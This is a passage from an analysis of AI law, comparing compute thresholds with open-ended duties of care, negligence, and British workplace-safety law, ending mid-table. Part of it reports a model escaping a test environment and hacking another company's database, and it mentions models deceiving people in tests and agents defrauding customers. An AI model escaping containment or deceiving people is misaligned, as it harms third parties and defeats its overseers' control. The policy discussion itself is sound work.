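A company asking its lawyers what the law requires counts as an application here, even if no court hears the case. This matters for AI because many more developers have to ask whether a law covers them than have to comply with it. Suppose 500 companies train or modify language models and a law covers five of them. A determinate trigger that costs an extra $10 million to write pays for itself if it saves each of the 500 companies $20,000, a plausible price for legal advice on whether a model counts as "frontier". A determinate duty with the same extra cost would have to save each of the five covered companies $2 million.

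A compute trigger is probably also easier to write as a rule than a safety duty is. A legislature can state the trigger in a sentence, but specifying in advance exactly how a developer must make frontier AI safe would require answers that researchers don't yet have. The model therefore supports a rule more clearly for the trigger than for the duty.

A legislature can easily write a number into law, but choosing the right number takes research, which Kaplow's model treats as part of writing the rule. In *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article in the law journal *JOLT Digest*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that the EU and the United States chose different thresholds without explaining why. Several states then adopted 10^26 from the revoked executive order. A legislature that copies a number avoids the research but loses the benefit of a number that fits its purpose.

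The conclusion about duties could also change as the number of covered models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If a rule saved $0.4 million per model, it would save between $41 million and $122 million in total, more than enough to justify an extra $10 million of drafting. That calculation favors rules in two ways. It counts each model as a separate application, but a company with ten similar models can reuse most of its legal advice, so 200 models may mean far fewer than 200 applications. It also assumes the rule stays useful long enough to recover its cost. With five applications a year, the rule in the example would need five years to break even, and a detailed rule about AI testing might be out of date by then.

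Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to act on a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Under an open-ended duty, some people will guess instead of paying for advice, and their guesses affect how much care they take.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and open-ended duties from the choice between simple and detailed law. A single compute threshold is about the simplest rule anyone could write, and much of its over- and under-inclusiveness comes from that simplicity. A legislature can improve the fit by adding detail while keeping the trigger determinate. The revoked executive order did this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. Each addition takes work to draft and gives developers one more thing to check.

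### Why compute, and not some other number

The determinacy argument would work equally well for any number that developers can measure. The number of letters in a model's name is perfectly determinate. To defend compute in particular, Heim and Koessler list six features:

- It tracks risk. The link runs through the scaling laws.
- It is easy to measure. The calculation is fairly simple and cheap.
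- It is hard to circumvent. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the law will usually get a weaker model.
- It is available early. A developer can estimate the total before training and calculate it before release.
- Outsiders can verify it. A cloud company, for example, can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's technical secrets.
- It tracks cost. A high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford large training runs, and so can also afford to comply.

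Only the first feature connects compute to danger, and Heim and Koessler qualify it the most. The others explain why a regulator might prefer compute to a measure that tracks danger more closely. The claim about circumvention holds for a given architecture and training method. A developer that finds a more efficient method can use less compute without making a weaker model. Heim and Koessler count this as gradual technical progress, not evasion.

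Rival metrics do better on some of these features and worse on others.

| Metric | When the developer knows it | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Crude guide to risk |
| Parameters | Before training | Ignores how much data the model learns from |
| Cost of compute | Before training, as an estimate | Changes with prices |
| Number of users | After release | Comes too late to affect the release |
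| Benchmark scores | Once there is a model to test | Depend on the choice and conduct of the tests |
| Pre-training loss | During or after pre-training | Leaves out later training |

Parameters are the easiest to count, but a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The Commission's guidelines include an anonymous model with 600 million parameters. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Another model had 3.8 billion parameters, but training it on only 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model used about 1.7 times as much compute, and only it passes the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. The Commission prefers compute because it combines model size and training data in one number, so the law doesn't need a threshold for each.

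Even the cost of compute can depend on judgment, so two honest developers could have disagreed about whether SB 1047 covered the same model. The bill would have priced the operations at average cloud rates, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Clark's estimate of $104 million for 10^26 operations falls to about $69 million without its allowance for failed runs and bugs, well under the bill's $100 million threshold.

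The number of people a model reaches matters for some harms, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute to catch the most widely used models. But user numbers are little help with a model that is dangerous on the day its developer releases it, or one that the developer uses only internally.

Benchmark scores are closer than compute to what the law is meant to address, because they measure what a model can do. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are a better proxy for risk but say they are much harder to carry out. A score can depend on the prompts, the tools the tester allows and how much effort the tester makes. It also comes too late for a duty that should begin before training, such as protecting the model from theft while it is being built. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose.

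Heim and Koessler also consider *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw total for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a run of 5 × 10^24 would count as 10^25. This would partly fix the problem with efficiency. But someone would have to estimate how much each new method helped, and developers often keep their methods secret.

A newer candidate for a trigger is pre-training loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures over time and proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, calls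 loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code.

According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki had listed four difficulties with limiting pre-training loss: it is hard to compare between companies, it is remote from tests that people can act on, it misses progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game a limit on loss, though less easily than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because loss is at least a concrete measurement. This is the determinacy argument for compute thresholds, applied to loss. Compute has the advantage that an operation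 count means the same thing at any company, whereas two companies may measure loss on different texts.

### What counts as training compute

Even a compute figure depends on how the compute is counted. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that no standard method existed, but they thought the details would rarely matter because the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% difference in counting equals a little over two months of growth.

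The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an open-ended rule that compute counts if it contributes to a model's capabilities, and they give examples. The Commission considered a complete list impossible because training methods are varied and change quickly.

Some of the examples settle unclear cases. If a developer merges two existing models, the compute used to build each one counts. The compute for a separate reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, doesn't count, and neither does repeating a calculation to save memory. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

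The Commission's examples don't cover some other cases. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best one. The developer needed the four rejected versions to make the selection, so they resemble discarded synthetic samples, which count toward the total. But they also resemble failed experiments, which don't. Counting them could raise the total by a factor of five.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all five. Their first principle is that a developer should count everything it spends on a project, including abandoned branches and any "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train the final one. They object to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. They argue that a narrow count invites creative compliance,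 because developers could move work into exempt activities.

Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the R1 teacher model.

Casper and colleagues make two exceptions. Developers would not count the compute behind freely available models and datasets made by others, partly because it is often impossible to trace. Regulators could still count anything developers had released themselves within, say, the previous six months, to stop them from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving out its compute. Developers could also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission counts that training because it counts all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, so a developer just under 10^25 would have a small reason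 to skip such training.

Under the remaining principles, which are procedural, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check. Regulators would review the thresholds and counting methods regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Exceeding either the cost or the compute threshold would trigger the law, since a developer can trade one for the other. For example, paying people to write data costs more than generating it by machine but avoids the large amount of compute that generation needs. SB 1047 instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid the law by staying under either one.

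An invented developer shows how much the method can matter. The amounts below are in units of 10^24 operations.

| Compute spent on | Amount | Heim and Koessler | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Unpublished synthetic data | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| An in-house teacher model | 3 | – | – | 3 |
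| Abandoned training runs | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **9** | **13** |

Only the last method puts the model above the European threshold. The example assumes that the abandoned runs contributed to the final model only through what the researchers learned from them.

Later training matters more now than it did when Heim and Koessler proposed leaving it out of the compute count. Apart from one small robotics model, it had added at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. However, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reported that compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If a developer uses as much compute for later training as for pre-training, leaving out later training halves the count. But Epoch AI also warns that the combined figure may become a worse guide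 to capability.

The duties of a company that modifies another company's model can also depend on what the original developer has published. The Commission generally treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, that is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the original developer has kept its figure secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B may therefore escape a provider's duties if it can find or estimate that figure, and incur them if it can't.

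The Commission asks providers to report their totals to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, but accepts an error of 30%. They must also record their method and assumptions. With that margin, a provider can't be sure which side of the European threshold it is on if its estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26, and if models are spread about as densely around the threshold, roughly four would be in this uncertain range. Most developers would be well outside it. This leaves far fewer uncertain cases than an open-ended trigger would, though the number could grow if developers aim for totals just under the threshold.

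A provider in the uncertain range can also avoid the problem fairly easily by notifying the Commission. The American state laws have no published margin of error, so a developer near 10^26 has to rely more on its own reading of the statute.

### Whether an outsider can check

The premise that outsiders can check compute use falls furthest short in practice. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it can't easily tell which chip-hours went into a particular model or whether an abandoned run should count. If a developer uses its own data centres, there may be no cloud company to check its usage.

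Events in late 2026 showed how little outsiders knew about the compute used to train leading models. Sacks put it at roughly 10^27 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that a few days later Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent frontier models had used no more than 10^26, and many considerably less. Only a further clarification on Twitter established that this included reinforcement learning. The public learned Anthropic's figure only because the company chose to disclose it. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's statement left room for larger models. But they differ by a factor of ten, which determines whether a model crosses the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

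Some laws require outsiders to know how much compute a developer used. Under a US Treasury rule in force since January 2025, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, American investors need to find this out about companies in another country. The rule prohibits certain investments involving Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological data. Investors must also notify the Treasury about some deals involving systems above 10^23.

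Better records would help regulators measure compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computing jobs, with the chip-hours and purpose of each. They don't think their basic method could withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat, but they estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The proposal is meant to check how a company divides its compute between research and other uses, so an auditor enforcing a threshold would also have to link the jobs to particular models. Still, 6% would be much better than the 30% error the Commission accepts, and outside checking seems possible if a government is willing to require the records.

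### Bright lines without FLOP

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that the criteria for coverage must be clear, and that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and "chill innovation". But they doubt that legislators are right to count computing operations, mainly because better architectures and distillation let developers build capable models with fewer of them.

They also worry that a threshold set in operations would steer developers towards architectures that need fewer operations, whether or not these are safer. They think a government that wants this result, for example to save energy, should pursue it openly. They also suggest that some developers might stop training at the threshold and release models that are more error-prone, biased and harmful than fully trained ones. They give no example of a developer doing this, and it isn't obvious that an undertrained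 model would be more dangerous overall, since it would make more mistakes but be less capable of serious damage.

Thresholds based on other measures would also affect developers' choices. A limit on parameters would reward small models trained for longer, and a limit on users might encourage a company to split one product into several. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list these alternatives, along with revenue, benchmarks and types of use, but don't choose one. They describe Colorado's AI law, which covers systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Under this trigger, a company doesn't have to count operations, but it does have to judge whether its system was a substantial factor, which is much closer to the qualitative test Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn wanted to avoid.

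## The case for open-ended safety duties

Colorado's law creates some uncertainty by requiring a company to judge whether its AI system was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Supporters of broad safety duties would accept more uncertainty so that the law can target harm directly instead of through a proxy. They want the law to state what a developer must prevent and let the developer work out how.

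The legal scholar Sunstein (1995) made the general argument in *Problems with Rules*. Lawmakers write a rule before they see the cases it will govern, so changing circumstances can make it outdated. A rule with clear limits also lets people cause the same harm in ways that are technically exempt. Sunstein did not want to abolish rules, since having none creates problems of its own. The article suggests, among other things, letting officials and citizens apply rules less rigidly, much as the European Commission can exempt a model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

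### What a broad duty can reach

A compute threshold identifies dangerous models only while training compute is a good indicator of danger. If a new method lets a developer build the same model with a tenth of the operations, the model may drop below the threshold without becoming any safer. A duty to take reasonable care still applies to the developer, and the legislature doesn't have to amend the law.

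In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale Law School professor Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument for negligence, a branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Ramakrishnan points out that one model can work as a chatbot, a tool or an agent that carries out plans by itself. A model can also do harm without being sold, for example if thieves steal its weights or its developer uses it carelessly in-house. Negligence law can cover all these cases, while product liability law would miss many of them because it deals mainly with goods that companies sell.

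In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and carried out a hacking operation against another company's database. Two years earlier, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had described a similar hypothetical, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test and the worm gets out and damages machines around the world. A duty of care can apply to both events even if no legislator thought of either.

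A broad duty depends much less on the legislature's foresight than a rule does, but it still depends on the developer's, because courts usually refuse damages for harm that the defendant could not have foreseen. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, says that a developer need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

A broad duty also makes the developer look for precautions. To write a detailed rule, officials would have to know which tests and safeguards work, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. Under a duty of care, a company that knows of a cheap safeguard can't wait for a regulator to discover it. Choi adds that laws based on technical attributes such as training compute let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause, whereas negligence law examines how carefully people did their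 work.

A broad duty of care has no compute threshold below which developers are exempt. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties, while one whose largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 has several. A duty of care can also require more than regulations do, because courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

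### The four elements of negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not. Suppose the escaped worm wrecks a hospital's servers and the hospital sues the developer.

- **Duty.** The developer must have owed the hospital a duty of care. This is usually easy to show, because courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others.
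- **Breach.** The developer must have taken less than reasonable care, perhaps by testing the worm on a computer with an internet connection.
- **Causation.** The worm would not have reached the hospital if the developer had taken care, and the damage must not be too remote a consequence. The developer might reply that the worm would have beaten even good containment.
- **Damage.** The hospital must have suffered an actual injury, normally to people or property. If an engineer had deleted the worm before it reached anyone, nobody could sue, however careless the test was.

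Most of the open-endedness is in breach. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of it in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose. On this account, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution lowers the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Juries don't normally work through the formula. Under California's instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted.

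This weighing allows a court to find a whole industry careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 decision about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. The paper argues that voluntary technical standards can acquire legal force in the same way. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which a court could use as evidence of reasonable practice even if few companies follow it.

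### A worked example

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The table applies the formula to each step up and adds a fourth programme to show where the duty stops.

| Programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost (B) | Extra harm avoided (P × L) | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
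| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion | Yes |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion | Yes |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | 0.4% × $200 billion = $800 million | Yes |
| Extreme (added) | $1.2 billion | 0.05% | $1 billion | 0.05% × $200 billion = $100 million | No |

Under the formula, the developer should adopt the comprehensive programme but not the extreme one. If the possible damage were ten times as large, the extreme programme would break even. The duty therefore becomes stricter as models become more dangerous, without anyone rewriting it.

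The weak point is P, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Honest experts could easily disagree by enough to change the result, since even small differences matter. If the step to the comprehensive programme lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.4, it would avoid only $100 million of expected harm, which is less than its $150 million cost.

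A precaution's burden can also include benefits that the public loses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of releasing a model that can find flaws in software. Some criminals would use it, but so would people who defend computer systems, and if similar models were already common, the release might do more good than harm. A court applying negligence law can weigh these benefits against the harm. Under *strict liability*, the main alternative, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has less reason to release a model whose benefits go mostly to other people.

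The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that negligence law can't deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court can't identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless, and cites a British judge who said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there. The reply seems legally right, but a jury would have to decide whether a whole technology was worth releasing, which is much harder than deciding whether a tug should have had a radio.

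### A harm larger than the company

Ramakrishnan's imaginary developer has assets of $5 billion. It can't lose more than that, so a 1% risk of a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage gives it an expected loss of $50 million, not $2 billion. The next table adds this expected loss to the price of each programme. Under negligence law, a developer that meets the level of care set by the court pays no damages.

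| Programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires "advanced" | Negligence, if the court requires "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | **$60 million** | $60 million | **$60 million** |
| Advanced | $75 million | **$50 million** | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The figures in bold are the developer's cheapest choices. Under strict liability, it buys only the basic programme. Negligence law can do better, because the developer can escape liability by taking enough care. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, as it should under the formula, a developer that cares only about money will still choose the basic one and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

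Ramakrishnan says that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, and that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. On these figures, the incentive is too weak for the comprehensive programme, which is the cheapest choice only for a developer with more than $30 billion, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. The figures exclude reputation and conscience, either of which might make the incentive strong enough.

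Liability could make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little to lose, and may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that such a company might speed up its efforts to build superhuman AI.

Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer could charge careless developers more. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may be unable to price risks this uncertain, and that they usually insist on a cap. The US nuclear industry has had both compulsory insurance and a cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap limits what the industry pays but not how much damage an accident can do. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to investigate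 the risk. This would give directors a personal stake in preventing a catastrophe, but it would not raise $200 billion for the victims.

### Proving carelessness

Even when a developer can pay damages, an injured person has to prove breach, which is difficult when nobody agrees on good practice. Choi notes that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have had little success. In its framework, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risk.

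Choi suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. Where doctors disagree, a doctor who follows a recognised minority school has taken enough care. This would give developers more room to try different methods, and courts could still punish practices that everyone in the field considers unacceptable. But it would give up the main advantage of the tugboat decision. If every leading developer cut its safety testing to keep up with the others, short testing could become the custom and so count as enough care.

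Ramakrishnan would keep the ordinary duty of reasonable care but make breach easier to prove. Injured people may struggle to find independent experts, because many specialists have worked for the leading AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore asks courts to adopt a *behavioural malfunction doctrine*. If a model has behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had taken reasonable care.

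Courts can already infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens through negligence. To draw a similar inference from an AI malfunction, they would need to decide what counts as a malfunction, which is difficult. One option is to count behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Another is to count behaviour that violates a clear public expectation of safety. The first option would make the duty more determinate, since courts could use existing definitions of fraud or theft.

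Ramakrishnan also asks courts to widen the duty. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer loses money but suffers no physical injury or property damage, and negligence law provides a remedy for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The lack of physical injury or property damage can also leave a child without a remedy for severe distress after a chatbot's sexualised conversation.

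A general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would be far too broad. It might make developers liable for retiring a chatbot that users had grown attached to. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person committed them. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court offers some precedent. It let a negligent supervision claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, and emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, about the risk from that employee. Developers have seen their models deceive people in tests, so they would find it hard to claim they had no warning.

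Kierans and colleagues direct their proposals to policymakers, standards bodies and companies rather than courts. They want developers to document their safety decisions in much more detail, including the trade-offs they made and why. They argue that these records would help outsiders check safety claims and protect careful developers from liability. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, thinks liability gives companies a reason not to investigate dangers, because an investigation creates evidence that the company knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages.

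A duty of care could plausibly encourage AI companies to search for dangers or discourage them from doing so, and which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a regulator requires safety records. Kierans and colleagues rely partly on research into the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation could reduce an operator's liability. But nuclear operators have to keep safety records anyway. An AI company with no such obligation can choose not to look for dangers, and a duty of care might then discourage the search that its supporters want.

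### The Health and Safety at Work Act

Britain has relied on a broad safety duty for half a century. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and has a similar duty to other people its work puts at risk.

The meaning of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case from 1949. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a section of underground roadway collapsed on Mr Edwards and killed him, and the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled for his widow. Its test, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*, has four steps:

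1. The owner estimates the risk.
2. The owner estimates the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble".
3. The owner must take the precaution unless there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.
4. In a dispute, the owner has to prove the disproportion.

The *Edwards* test is stricter than B < P × L because the injured person doesn't have to prove that the precaution was worth taking, and because a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it avoids. If a further AI safeguard cost $150 million and avoided $100 million of expected harm, a developer could omit it under the negligence formula but probably not under *Edwards*. The extreme programme, which costs ten times the harm it avoids, looks much more likely to be grossly disproportionate, though the test gives no ratio.

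One judge, Lord Mance, criticised the test in *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 case under older factory legislation, according to the trade magazine SHP. If later courts took his view, the British duty would move closer to ordinary negligence.

Parliament passed the 1974 Act after a committee chaired by Lord Robens reported on workplace safety in 1972. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts the committee's complaint that Britain had "too much law of the wrong type", with nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. A new regulation took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Because technology was changing so quickly, the committee called the job of keeping the regulations current "endless and increasingly hopeless".

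According to the committee, nobody had broken a specific regulation in about five out of six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented most of them. This is good evidence that a long list of rules can miss most of the harm it is meant to prevent. It doesn't show that a general duty would have prevented those accidents, since some may have had no affordable remedy.

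Robens wanted an Act that stated the basic principles of responsibility, with regulations and non-statutory codes of practice to fill in the detail. Trade unions were suspicious, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) told the committee that safety would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. The Labour MP Neil Kinnock mocked the report's message as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." Robens was also an awkward champion of self-regulation because he had chaired the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips buried a school at Aberfan. The TUC still joined the employers' federation in pressing for the proposals to become law. Under the Act, ministers kept the power to make specific regulations, so inspectors did not have to rely on general duties alone.

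### Acting before the harm

Critics of negligence law most often complain that courts act too late. A judgment can take years, and most claims settle first, so the law develops slowly even when injuries are plentiful. Damages are also a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

Open-ended duties can avoid this weakness of negligence lawsuits. Under the British Act, an employer can commit an offence by exposing people to a risk even if nobody gets hurt, and an inspector can order dangerous work to stop. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same powers over a developer that was about to release a model without reasonable safeguards. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would also have applied before any harm occurred.

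An AI inspector may have to judge whether a set of tests would have revealed a hidden ability, which is harder than seeing that a factory machine has no guard. The people best qualified to make that judgment mostly work for the developers. This weakens the argument for relying on developers' greater knowledge, because someone else still has to check their work.

In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge, and Ramakrishnan concluded that independent experts or officials urgently needed legal power to check developers' work before any harm occurred. On this view, negligence law remains a useful backstop in case the industry captures regulators or regulators lack the necessary skill.

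### Fair notice

A developer can fairly ask how to obey a duty whose content a court will settle later. British employers have had such a duty for decades, yet their regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says there is "little guidance from the courts" on what reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable means. *Reclaiming health*, Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review of British safety law, found that respondents overwhelmingly supported the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" because it keeps precautions in proportion to risk. It also found general confusion about what the phrase means in practice, and many small businesses struggled to interpret it.

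The objection is weaker for the largest AI companies, which employ safety researchers and lawyers and know more about their models than any court does. Choi also notes that reasonable care doesn't normally require a developer to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. A hobbyist is in a worse position. Choi says courts would expect an unpaid AI modeller to know the same basic concepts as a paid expert, and without a trigger to exempt small projects, the hobbyist has to work out what those concepts are.

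Codes of practice reduce the uncertainty without turning the duty into a fixed list. Under the 1974 Act, a court can treat an employer's failure to follow an approved code as proof of a breach, unless the employer shows that it met the duty another way. Employers can therefore follow the code for certainty, or use a better method and be ready to defend it. The EU's Code of Practice gives providers of general-purpose AI models a similar choice.

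## The case for using thresholds only as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds want legislatures to use them only to decide which models to examine more closely, and to use a more accurate test to decide what happens next. On this view, a law needs both a compute threshold and an open-ended safety duty because they serve different purposes.

Heim and Koessler would use metrics that are easy to measure, such as training compute, to trigger cheap, provisional requirements, and save costly or final ones for metrics that track risk more closely. Notifying a regulator costs a developer little if its model turns out to be harmless, but an order to withhold the model could cost billions. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, which can start at the compute threshold if the developer may drop them once tests show that the model doesn't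 need them.

Heim and Koessler find the same approach in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then carries out a fuller ecological assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create. A platform's size is a good reason to check for harm, even though large platforms aren't necessarily harmful.

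Testing every model for dangerous capabilities, the obvious alternative to a compute threshold, is expensive, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that such tests often come late. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article published in the weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that compulsory testing of every new model would ruin many start-ups and mostly cover models that nobody had reason to fear.

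The case for using a compute threshold as a first filter depends on how much testing it avoids and how much danger it misses. To take invented numbers, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and a full set of tests costs $500,000 per model. Testing them all would cost $500 million. If the threshold selects 20 of them, the cost falls to $10 million. Now suppose that five of the 1,000 are dangerous and the threshold selects four of those. Testing every model would catch the fifth for an extra $490 million, which would be worth paying if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

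### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide the work among three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | What it measures | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Selecting models for scrutiny and early precautions | Very rough guide to risk |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Triggering safeguards, including a pause | Leaves out who might misuse the model and how well society is prepared |
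| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Helping to set capability thresholds and informing major decisions | Estimates are unreliable |

Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators look at the yearly risk of death that each plant poses to a member of the public. They treat a risk above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

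In principle, Koessler and colleagues would like risk thresholds to decide when a developer needs more safeguards, because these thresholds refer directly to the harm the law is meant to prevent. But there is little data on AI accidents, and companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help choose them. They add that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

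### One model through three stages

A hypothetical company plans to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. This exceeds the law's compute threshold of 10^26, so the company notifies the regulator, protects the model against theft and prepares to test it for dangerous capabilities, although nobody has yet decided that Heron is dangerous.

The company also needs a capability threshold. It starts from the regulator's risk threshold, under which no model may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. It then builds a *risk model*, a map of the steps from the AI model to the harm. It estimates that 50 criminal groups would try to misuse Heron in a year and that 10% of them would get past its ordinary safeguards. Each group that got past them would have a 0.01% chance of causing such an attack if Heron can help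 only with routine hacking, and a 1% chance if Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in power-grid software without expert help.

Multiplying the three figures gives the approximate added risk:

| Heron's ability and safeguards | Groups that try | Share that get past the safeguards | Chance of success | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine hacking, ordinary safeguards | 50 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05 points |
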